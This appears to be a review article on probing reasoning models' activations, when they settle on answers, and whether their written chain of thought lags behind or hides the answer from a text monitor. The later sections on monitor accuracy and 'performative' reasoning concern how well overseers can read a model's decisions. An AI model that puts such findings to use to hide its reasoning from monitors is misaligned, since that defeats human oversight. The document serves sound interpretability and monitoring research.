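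To test whether the model used these early values, Kudo's team replaced activations with ones from a problem in which B had a different value, a method called activation patching. The final answer always changed when they did this where the probe could read B, and never changed when they did it where the probe couldn't. But when they also made the model keep its original written steps, the answer always followed the text rather than the altered activations. The early value therefore seems to have affected the answer through what the model wrote.

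These were 2024 models solving tiny problems. Boppana's later results show that the approach doesn't extend directly to long, natural traces. The five-hundredth token of such a trace could be part of a calculation, a conclusion or a digression, and a single set of probe weights would have to work for all three.

A researcher can still choose a position that is the same in every trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. It averages the activations at that colon separately for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracts one average from the other:

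w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The closer a new activation's direction is to that of w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Probe results from before the reasoning begins are relevant to whether the reasoning is post-hoc, which a later section discusses.

### Will the answer be right?

Other probes predict whether the answer will be correct, but not which answer it will be. Difficulty matters much more for this task because the model is more likely to answer a hard question wrong, whereas knowing that a question is hard doesn't help to predict whether the model will choose A or C.

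In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's traces for 1,500 maths problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. A baseline using next-token entropy and prefix length reached at most 0.59 at eight tokens. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances of success very early.

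But knowing whether a problem was easy or hard would give nearly as good a prediction. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. It follows that 72.6% of its correct answers were to easy problems and 82.0% of its wrong answers were to hard ones. A predictor that knew only this label would have

AUROC = .726 × .820 + ½ × (.726 × .180 + .274 × .820) = 0.77

The first term is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is to an easy problem and a randomly chosen wrong answer is to a hard one. The second term covers pairs with the same difficulty label, each of which counts as half. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so it did more than distinguish easy problems from hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each group, so the probe may still be partly detecting difficulty. The traces were limited to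 512 tokens, and 566 reached that limit, so some answers marked wrong may come from attempts that were cut off.

David's probe did worse on longer prefixes. He attributes this to selection, because easy problems finish early and the longer prefixes come mostly from hard ones. Selection can affect any curve of probe accuracy against the number of tokens.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests the difficulty explanation directly. It splits the pairs behind an AUROC into those from the same problem and those from different problems:

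AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs where both attempts were at the same problem. David had one attempt per problem, so λ was zero and his result couldn't separate good from bad attempts at the same problem.

The paper approximately reproduced David's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 128 problems, each with 256 attempts. After four tokens, the AUROC across problems was 0.849, similar to his. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

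A result near chance after four tokens isn't surprising, because attempts at the same problem have barely had time to differ and four tokens will rarely change where a trace is going. The failure at 512 tokens is more informative, since the attempts have had more time to differ by then. A new probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. Most of its signal came from three problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

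Problem difficulty alone can produce high scores. The paper predicted whether each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 would succeed from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This method used neither the question text nor the trace, yet its AUROC of 0.873 is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that probe studies report.

The paper leaves open whether probes can detect errors in a particular attempt, because its comparison within problems covers only one small model, maths, and the first 512 tokens.

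### Earlier layers, later steps and intermediate answers

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, compared correctness probes with BERT, an older language model that reads only the text. They used two chat models and three sets of maths problems, balanced so that half the answers were correct and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the probe, followed by that of BERT:

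| Model and dataset | Before the reasoning | After the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 60.0%, 53.5% | 69.4%, 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad | 76.4%, 69.1% | 75.9%, 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cn-K12 | 69.1%, 66.2% | 70.9%, 62.4% |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 64.7%, 60.1% | 80.2%, 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Olympiad | 71.8%, 68.8% | 75.9%, 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Cn-K12 | 67.1%, 65.5% | 71.4%, 68.5% |

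The probe did better in every row, but often only slightly. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points. On the Olympiad problems, BERT got most of the way from chance to the probe's accuracy using only the question.

Afzal's team conclude that the activations contain information about the calculation that isn't in the words. But the difference could also reflect BERT's weaker understanding of mathematical text. A newer model reading the same text would be a stronger baseline.

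For Llama on the Olympiad and Cn-K12 problems, reading the reasoning hardly improved the probe's predictions. We would expect this if the probe mostly detects difficulty, since it can already do that from the question. On AQuA, reading more of the trace improved the probe's predictions. For Mistral, it also improved BERT's, and the team suggest this is partly because Mistral often wrote in its wrong traces that there seemed to be a mistake in the answer options.

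In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at intermediate answers instead. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct. They trained their probe on the last layer's activation at the end of each piece. The probe could have a hidden layer, but a linear probe was often enough.

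For an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH still reached 0.76 on AIME, but it was much less well calibrated there, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rising from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME. A probe can therefore rank answers reasonably well on new problems even when its confidence is far off, which matters when stopping the model at a fixed confidence threshold.

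They also trained probes on earlier points in each piece, before the answer appeared. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, compared with 79% at the end. They interpret this as evidence that the activations contain information about whether a coming answer will be correct. Part of the accuracy could again come from the problem's difficulty, since the problem is the same throughout.

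Zhang's data allow a better test, because a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers. But in the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, most traces proposed only one answer. Every intermediate answer in such a trace has the same label, so the probe can classify them all correctly just by identifying the problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* predicts that controlling for the question would substantially reduce Zhang's results, but it doesn't test this.

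*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty and kept only responses that hadn't stated an answer by the point where the probe read them. Across questions, activations raised the AUROC by only about 0.05 over a baseline that included features of the question. In 73 pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher about 74% of the time, which suggests that it detected something besides difficulty. In a second set of pairs, however, the correct response stated its answer later than the wrong one 78% of the time, so the probe may have been detecting how soon the answer was coming.

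### Other things a probe might read

Probes can pick up on accidental patterns in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni's team found an internal feature that distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a period and the human texts in a space.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training. A probe can predict errors on this benchmark by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper argues that a probe's accuracy is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a classifier using features of the prompt, and that probing studies usually leave out this comparison.

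The more serious problem for probes that predict the coming answer is that the text may already contain it. Once a model has written "so it must be B", its activations will reflect those words, and a probe that predicts B adds nothing to what the text already shows. Boppana's team address this by comparing their probes with a text monitor given the same prefix. The section on whether the written reasoning lags behind covers that comparison.

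A probe can also read information that the model doesn't need. In one of Kudo's problem types, the model had to find A from A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, but the question also included C = 4 + 5, which doesn't affect A. The probe still read the value of C with 99.1% accuracy before the trace began.

Different controls deal with these problems:

| Control | What it checks | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | Whether the probe only reads difficulty or topic | *It's the Problem, Not the Path*; *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*; *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*; Afzal and colleagues, with BERT |
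| Comparing attempts at one question | The same, with difficulty held fixed | *It's the Problem, Not the Path*; *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* |
| Text-only baseline | Whether the words of the trace are enough | Afzal and colleagues, with BERT; Boppana and colleagues, with a text monitor |
| Reading before an answer appears | Whether the probe repeats a stated answer | *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*; Zhang and colleagues, in one experiment; David, for obvious cases |
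| Random labels | Whether the chance level is right | Boppana and colleagues |
| Changing the activations | Whether the model uses the information | Kudo and colleagues |

If a probe can predict the model's answer from its activations on the question alone, that is evidence that the model has its answer before reasoning. In a study of how the answer develops during reasoning, the same probe serves as the baseline, and only accuracy above that baseline can be attributed to the trace.

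The choice of layer can also inflate results. If a researcher trains one probe per layer and reports the best test score, that score will tend to be partly due to luck. The fair method is to choose the layer using separate validation questions and then test it once. David and Zhang's team avoided the choice by using only the last layer, though the information may be clearer in another layer.

Boppana's team used test accuracy both to search for training settings and to pick the layer they report, which can inflate the reported accuracy. On 528 MMLU questions, the standard error at 88% accuracy is at most about 1.4 percentage points, so lucky selection can't explain the gap between the attention and linear probes. On 157 GPQA questions, the standard error could be as large as 3.7 points for DeepSeek-R1, enough for the choice of layer to matter when methods differ by only a few points.

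## When does a model settle on its answer?

The commitment point is the step from which a model's answer no longer changes, so it depends on what counts as a change. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied two definitions to the same traces. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cross a grid by moving left, right, up or down, and made it choose a move at up to 80 points in each trace. The model's preferred move last changed 49% of the way through the trace, but the probability of that move stayed above .8 only from 65% onwards (both medians).

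### Four definitions

Let Pᵢ(a) be the probability of answer a after step i, and let aᵢ be the leading answer at that step. The simplest definition uses the last change of the forced answer. The commitment point c is the first step from which the leading answer stays the same:

c = min { i : aⱼ = aᵢ for every j ≥ i }

Datta and colleagues record the step just before c, which they call t*, so c = t* + 1. If the answer never changes, they set t* to −1, so c = 0, which is the question itself.

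Scalena and colleagues use the largest jump in confidence. With mᵢ for the probability of the leading answer, the commitment point is

c = the step i with the largest mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁

A third definition requires an answer to be confident as well as stable. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues take the first step after which one answer stays at or above a threshold τ:

c(τ) = min { i : some answer a has Pⱼ(a) ≥ τ for every j ≥ i }

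The hold-for-k rule that Datta's team use as a filter gives a fourth. In symbols, it accepts the leading answer at step i only if

aᵢ = aᵢ₋₁ = … = aᵢ₋ₖ₊₁

Until then, the previously accepted answer stands. The commitment point is the step at which the accepted answer changes for the last time.

Here are the numbers for the invented six-step example, assuming that the filter starts from the answer at step 0:

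| Step | Leading answer | Its probability | Change | Accepted answer (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | .40 | | A |
| 1 | A | .55 | +.15 | A |
| 2 | B | .50 | −.05 | A |
| 3 | A | .60 | +.10 | A |
| 4 | B | .88 | +.28 | A |
| 5 | B | .93 | +.05 | A |
| 6 | B | .95 | +.02 | B |

The last change and the largest jump both put the commitment point at step 4, as does a threshold of .8. A threshold of .9 puts it at step 5, and a threshold of .96 gives no commitment point. The hold-for-3 rule accepts B only at step 6. With k = 4, it would never accept B, and the filtered trajectory would end in A even though the model answered B.

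Hold-for-k is the only one of the four that works while the model is still writing, because the others depend on the rest of the trace.

### What can move the commitment point

Suppose B leads from step 20 of a 200-step trace to the end, except at step 190, where A leads. The last change is at step 191, and any lasting threshold also gives step 191 or later. Hold-for-3 gives step 22. The last change and the lasting threshold are therefore very sensitive to a single late reversal, and long traces have more steps at which one can occur.

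There is always a largest jump, even if confidence rises slowly and no step stands out. It is also calculated from the probability of whichever answer leads, which need not be the final answer. If answer A jumps from .30 to .90 at step 2 and answer B replaces it at step 5 with .85, the largest jump is still at step 2, although the model later dropped A. Such cases can't have been common in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, because cutting at the largest jump reproduced the final answer in every trace that Scalena's team kept.

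An appendix to their paper instead describes the confidence as the probability of the final answer's first token. The main definition fits their results better, because the confidence averaged .69 for intermediate answers that the model later dropped. Under the appendix's definition, that average couldn't be above .5, since the final answer wasn't yet leading.

The step at which a model settles also depends on which distribution the researcher measures. In the earlier example of 17 × 24 + 19 × 13, a threshold of .8 gives step 2 for forced answers but step 0 for continuations, because 97% of continuations already ended in 655 before the first step.

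Continuation shares also have sampling noise. Gonzàlez I Català's team ran 16 continuations per prefix, so an answer needs 13 of them to reach their threshold of .8. An answer with a true share of .9 will fall short about 7% of the time. Over 20 prefixes in a row, the chance that it falls short at least once is about 76%. Each dip moves the measured commitment point later, so their commitment points are probably too late on average.

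### How often the answer changes

Datta's team measured the last change on four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, maths problems with numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. They used 500 maths problems and 1,000 examples of each other task. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in 32% of queries overall, but the tasks differed greatly. This table gives the share of traces in which the answer never changed, first in the raw trajectory and then after the hold-for-k filter:

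| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric answer | Search query | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59%, 67% | 19%, 24% | 54%, 63% | 98%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51%, 59% | 21%, 25% | 60%, 75% | 97%, 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55%, 65% | 18%, 27% | 69%, 80% | 96%, 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68%, 73% | 31%, 38% | 60%, 80% | 99%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 56%, 64% | 10%, 15% | 75%, 97% | 87%, 96% |
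| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 50%, 61% | 8%, 13% | 88%, over 99% | 93%, 97% |

The models almost always chose the same tool with and without reasoning, while most numeric answers changed. This makes sense because a model can often match a request to a tool immediately but can seldom do a long calculation in a single pass. Model size, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, made little consistent difference.

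The 32% appears to come from the filtered trajectories. If we weight the four tasks by number of examples, the table's unrounded figures give 31% with the filter and 37% without it.

The brief flips that the filter is meant to remove were common on multiple-choice questions, where the Qwen3 models averaged 1.2 to 2.3 flips per trace, and on numeric questions, where they averaged 3.4 to 4.7. There were far fewer in search queries and hardly any in tool selection.

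The next table shows how many tokens the models wrote after the last change in the filtered trajectory, with the share of the trace in brackets:

| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric answer | Search query | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 867 (43%) | 1,193 (52%) | 107 (45%) | 856 (57%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,033 (43%) | 1,904 (60%) | 122 (47%) | 465 (47%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 784 (39%) | 1,717 (62%) | 79 (36%) | 307 (39%) |
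| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 869 (46%) | 1,830 (70%) | 82 (35%) | 37 (24%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 713 (46%) | 1,438 (52%) | 63 (29%) | 678 (55%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 361 (31%) | 467 (28%) | 12 (10%) | 147 (39%) |

The four figures for Qwen3-4B average 756, which matches the reported 760 tokens. Without the filter, the average would be 549. The filter ignores late flips, which raises the average by more than the delay it adds to each lasting change lowers it.

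These averages seem to leave out every trace in which the answer never changed, where all of the reasoning comes after the model has settled on its answer. If Datta's team had included those traces, the share for Qwen3-4B in tool selection would be close to 100% instead of 57%. The 57% is therefore an average over only about 12 of 1,000 traces.

The omission makes the share of reasoning that comes after the model settles on its answer look smaller than it is. On multiple-choice questions, 67% of Qwen3-4B's traces had no lasting change, and the rest had 43% of their tokens after the last change. If the traces with no lasting change count as 100%, the average is roughly 81%. For numeric answers, the same calculation gives about 63%.

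### One jump or a gradual rise

Datta's team count changes of the leading answer, so their results don't show whether confidence rises suddenly or slowly. Scalena and colleagues rescale each trace's confidence so that it starts at 0 and ends at 1:

(mᵢ − m₀) / (mₙ − m₀)

In the invented example, the value is (.60 − .40) / (.95 − .40) = .36 for step 3 and .87 for step 4. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, most values were close to 0 or 1. If confidence usually rose gradually, many steps would have values around .5.

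The largest jump in a trace was also a median of 4.6 times as large as the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9, from 3,119 traces). In the invented example, the ratio is only .28 / .15 = 1.9. Scalena's team conclude that a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, usually takes the model from having no firm answer to its final one. The figure of 4.6 is for gpt-oss-20b alone, so it is less clear how abrupt the change is in the other two models they studied.

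The same model behaved differently in Okcu's grid world. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from .35 in the first tenth of the trace to .92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, so the rise can't be explained by each trace making one clean jump. Even when the eventual move had a probability above .9, there was a 9% chance that the model would prefer another move at some later point.

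Part of the difference may come from the number of possible answers. A maths problem has a huge number, and the model has little reason to favour the right one until it has done the calculation. When there are only four moves to choose from, the model always has a plausible guess. Scalena's team also kept only traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This removes many traces in which confidence wavered without rising much, although confidence could still have risen gradually in the rest.

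Continuations tend to change more gradually when a problem has several valid solutions. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) sampled continuations on such puzzles and counted how many ended in the same solution as the original trace. The median share first reached 90% after 80% of the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, after 40% or 70% for a small Qwen3 model, and after 50% or 70% for an OLMo model, with the last two depending on puzzle size. The share rose over much of the trace and jumped where the model first tried out an assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". Before that choice, several solutions were still open. When a problem has one correct answer, a capable model's continuations may agree from the start.

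### Answers the model considers and drops

Scalena's team sort the steps of each trace into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence at the start and end of the trace. In the invented example, the threshold is .40 + ½ × (.95 − .40) = .675. A step counts as no guess if confidence is below the threshold, as a final guess if confidence is above it and the leading answer matches the one after the full trace, and as an intermediate guess otherwise.

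By this rule, the example has no intermediate guess, because A never gets above .60. A threshold 30% of the way up instead of halfway would be .565, and A would count as an intermediate guess at step 3. The team tested thresholds from 30% to 70%. Higher thresholds gave fewer intermediate guesses, as expected, but even at 70%, intermediate guesses outnumbered steps without a guess on the ZebraLogic puzzles, while gpt-oss-20b had very few on AIME 2025.

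Many MATH-500 traces went straight from no guess to the final answer. These averaged 306 tokens, while traces that passed through an intermediate guess averaged 688. The comparison doesn't show whether replacing a wrong answer takes extra text or whether harder problems lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers.

The guesses also tended to recur when the model attempted the same problem again. The team measured this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of guesses two traces share divided by the number of distinct guesses across the two traces combined. If one trace passes through 12 and 18, and another through 12, 18 and 20, the similarity is 2/3. The median similarity for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 was 0.71.

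Some guesses may be intermediate results, so the model may not be considering the same wrong hypotheses each time. Any trace for 17 × 24 + 19 × 13 is likely to contain 408, the product of 17 and 24, and a model forced to answer at that point may repeat it. Forced answers similarly mostly repeated the wrong numbers that Zhou and colleagues inserted.

Guesses also recurred at similar places across traces of the same problem. The median standard deviation of a guess's relative position was .005, compared with .011 for positions shuffled between problems. The shuffled figure is also very small, so much of this agreement isn't specific to the problem.

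### How training affects the curve

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared instruction-tuned, reasoning-trained and distilled models. They used commonsense questions and other tasks where earlier work had mostly found little benefit from written reasoning, as well as the harder science questions of GPQA. Instruction-tuned models learn to follow requests. Reasoning-trained models also go through reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, which leads them to write long traces before answering. Distilled models learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model, in this case DeepSeek-R1.

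| Type of model | Models tested | Final answer differs from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama-8B | 25% |
| Reasoning-trained | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |
| Distilled | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B and 32B, and Llama 8B | 65% |

In the instruction-tuned models, the probability of the final answer stayed nearly flat during reasoning on most tasks, but moved more on GPQA. In the distilled models it rose clearly, often sharply near the end. The reasoning-trained models were in between. The probability was often flat for Qwen3-32B except on GPQA, while for QwQ-32B it shifted more, even when the answer stayed the same. When reasoning-trained models changed their answer, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake than instruction-tuned models were.

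Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the sharp late increase as a sign that the distilled models needed the whole trace. But the increase often came at the last step, where a model is also likely to state its conclusion, so a forced answer after that step may only repeat a conclusion already in the text.

The distilled models' first answers were also poor. With four options, a random first guess would differ from the final answer 75% of the time, which isn't far above the observed 65%. The team found much higher entropy in these models before reasoning and attributed the difference to their training data. Alternatively, a model trained only on long traces may handle an empty one badly. If so, the first answer is weak evidence of what the model could work out from the question, and the 65% overstates how much reasoning changed its answers.

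In Gonzàlez I Català's comparison, instruction tuning was associated with earlier commitment to an answer, while a higher sampling temperature delayed it. Larger models also tended to commit earlier, but this effect was weaker and less consistent.

### Choosing actions

Datta's team found near-zero switching in tool selection, which suggests that models settle on actions very early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with linear probes, which could sometimes decode a tool-calling decision before the model had written any reasoning.

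This doesn't hold for all actions. In the grid world, the model had to read a map, collect a key and open a door, and in the median trace it wrote another 524 tokens after its preferred move settled. The move settled later in longer traces, 60% of the way through in the longest quarter of traces compared with 32% in the shortest quarter.

A default preference can also look like early commitment. When the model eventually moved right, it had given that move an average probability of .66 before any reasoning. For up and down, the figure was .14. Decisions to move right settled at 39% of the trace, and decisions to move down at 61%. In some of the early decisions, the model may just have kept its default choice.

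*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that settles late on whether to intervene or abstain. For most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than a classifier that read only the input text. The probe's AUROC then rose sharply at the end, to .976. When the decision came without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached .997. This shows that a probe can detect a decision that early, which makes it less likely that the probe in the reasoning version missed a decision the model had already made.

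### Difficulty or model family?

Scalena's team found that the position of the commitment boundary depended mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues, by contrast, found that performative reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things on different samples.

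Scalena's team dropped every trace in which the model was right without reasoning, which removes many easy cases. Suppose a model has its answer from the start in 80% of traces on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and settles halfway through the rest. The average commitment point is then 10% of the way through the trace on the easy benchmark and 40% on the hard one. If we drop the traces in which the model had its answer from the start, both averages become 50% and the effect of difficulty disappears.

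Their second filter, the required rise of .5 for the correct answer, should also remove nearly every trace that ends in a wrong answer, and errors may follow a different course. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images as input, got wrong. The model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of them, and in the second half in the rest. The study checked only five points per trace, so it could have missed changes in between.

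Relative positions also depend on how much a model writes after it has settled. If two models settle after 300 tokens, and one stops at 600 while the other goes on to 1,500, their commitment points are 50% and 20%. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-26B could therefore reflect how long each model keeps checking, as well as how quickly it finds the answer. Scalena's team also tested only one model from each family. In Datta's results, the position changed within a single model. Raising gpt-oss-20b's effort setting from medium to high increased the share of tokens after the last change of answer from 28% to 52% on numeric problems.

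"Difficulty" itself can mean that a model often gets the answer wrong, or that the answer takes many steps to work out. Datta's team tested three harder benchmarks, with these results after filtering:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 56% | 44% | 60% |
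| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 73% | 27% | 33% |

The model settled on its answer earliest on Humanity's Last Exam, where its accuracy was lowest, so low accuracy does not explain late commitment. It seldom had the knowledge to answer these questions, but it still kept its first guess on about half of them. It settled much later on AIME, where a long calculation could lead to the answer. When a model settles may depend more on how many useful steps it can carry out than on how often it fails.

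Gonzàlez I Català's team compared the influence of model and task directly, with sixteen models of up to 34 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Squaring their standard deviations gives each source's share of the variance in the commitment point:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .160 | 16% |
| Task | .065 | 3% |
| Combination of model and task | .167 | 17% |
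| Differences between traces of one model on one task | .322 | 64% |

The model mattered more than the task, which agrees with Scalena's result. But the four benchmarks are fairly easy by current standards, which limits how much the task could matter. As with the team's other measures, the largest component also reflects question difficulty and sampling noise. To separate these influences, a study would need to keep every trace, run several attempts at each question, and report token counts before and after the commitment point separately.

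## Does the written reasoning lag behind the model's answer?

Someone reading a reasoning trace may learn the model's answer as soon as the model settles on it, or only much later. To measure this delay, Boppana and colleagues ran a text monitor alongside their probes and forced answers, and used each method to predict the final answer from the same prefix of the trace.

### Three readings of one prefix

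The monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It receives the question, the four options and the trace so far, and has to infer which option the reasoning model will choose. It should reply A, B, C or D, or "N/A" if the text shows no clear direction. Under its prompt, it must not solve the question itself, and it must treat a passage that only goes through the options as neutral. Phrases such as "so this seems correct" count as evidence for an option, and phrases such as "this is unlikely" count as evidence against it.

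Boppana's team define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and either the probe or the forced answer. On MMLU-Redux, the easier benchmark, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer from the start of the trace, while the monitor did so only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three started with lower accuracy and improved gradually.

### How fast the gap closes

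The team summarise each comparison with a performativity rate. They fit a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy over the length of the trace, take the slope of each curve in every 5% bin, and average the difference:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
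| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | .012 | .010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | .227 | .185 |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe's accuracy rises steadily from .85 to .95 over a trace and the monitor's from .25 to .95. The slopes are .10 and .70 per trace, so the rate is .60, which is also the gap at the start. But if the monitor stayed .40 behind the probe throughout, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero, even though the monitor never became as accurate as the probe. DeepSeek-R1's rate of .012 on GPQA therefore means that the gap hardly changed, and readers have to check the accuracy curves to see how large it was.

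The team conclude that hard questions produce genuine reasoning, in which the text and the model's answer develop together. The evidence is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU. Poor transfer of the gpt-oss-120b probe to GPQA may explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because forced answers need no training and show the same pattern. Until near the end of gpt-oss-120b's GPQA traces, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong more often than either was right, so the .227 doesn't mean that the model usually had its answer early.

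Boppana's team point out that, apart from the difference in difficulty, MMLU mostly tests recall, while GPQA needs several steps of reasoning. A set of very obscure recall questions would help to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of needing several steps.

### Smaller models

Boppana's team ran the same MMLU comparison on four distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between probe and monitor was smaller for smaller models, especially in the first half of the trace. It closed faster in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in the distilled models. The team suggests that small models can recall fewer answers directly and need more of their reasoning to reach them, so their text follows their answers more closely. They left out GPQA because it was too hard for the small models.

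A weak probe would also produce a small gap. The probes were much less accurate in the small models than in DeepSeek-R1, and part of that difference may come from how well the probes trained. Forced answers could have settled this, but they gave odd results. In the two smallest models, their accuracy stayed well below the probe's. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, it fell in the second half of the trace, when the answer should have been getting clearer. The team suspect that these models answered from whatever calculation was in progress. The trend with size is plausible, but these data don't show how strong it is.

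### Do "wait" and "aha" mark real changes?

If a model often wrote "Wait, let me reconsider" while its answer was fixed, a reader could learn little from the phrase. Boppana's team had Gemini mark every "inflection point", meaning a step where the model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. They then separated out the traces where the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 traces met this criterion.

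| Inflection points per step | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | .015 | .033 |
| Realisation | .004 | .009 |
| Backtracking | .001 | .003 |
| Total | .020 | .045 |

For gpt-oss-120b, the probe was confident throughout 124 of 514 traces. The total rate of inflection points was .053 in those traces and .096 in the others. In both models, inflection points were about twice as frequent when the probe was less sure.

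Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but their figures support a weaker claim. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was .038 per step, which implies that the confident traces contained roughly 28% of all steps and 15% of all inflection points. That is about half their proportional share, so inflection points are still fairly common in confident traces. The other traces didn't all contain a large shift either, since a trace where the probe's confidence stayed at 85% throughout would be among them. Harder questions could also lower the probe's confidence and prompt more "waits" without any particular "wait" marking a change of answer.

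The team also tested whether inflection points tended to follow probe shifts. They defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and checked for an inflection point within the next ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in windows without one, but this wasn't true on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, but on GPQA the relationship was reversed. The team found no consistent pattern when they looked for probe shifts after inflection points, and changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially.

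A ten-step window is wide enough to include many reconsiderations by chance. gpt-oss-120b reconsidered at 6.4% of its steps, so about 48% of ten-step windows would contain at least one reconsideration if they were scattered at random. The team conclude that the timing varies between responses, models and benchmarks. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is less certain about this question, but only weak evidence that its answer is changing at that point.

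In one of their two case studies, the "New World Order" trace from the first section, the probe's reading never changed. The other case study uses a question about what the command `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The probe favoured B, which would be right in Python 2, and its reading for B reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to C. Both questions come from MMLU, so the reasoning can change the answer even on the easier benchmark.

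### Does a gap mean concealment?

A low score for the monitor can mean that the text hides the model's answer, or that the monitor was being careful. Its prompt states that "N/A" is better than guessing too early, whereas the probe and the forced answer always have to pick an option. The gap therefore depends on how "N/A" counts. Suppose that at one prefix the monitor abstains on 70 of 100 traces, names an option on the other 30 and gets 27 of those right, while the probe is right on 85:

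| Treatment of "N/A" | Monitor's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 27% | 58 points |
| Credited as a random guess among four | 44.5% | 40.5 points |
| Left out | 90% | −5 points |

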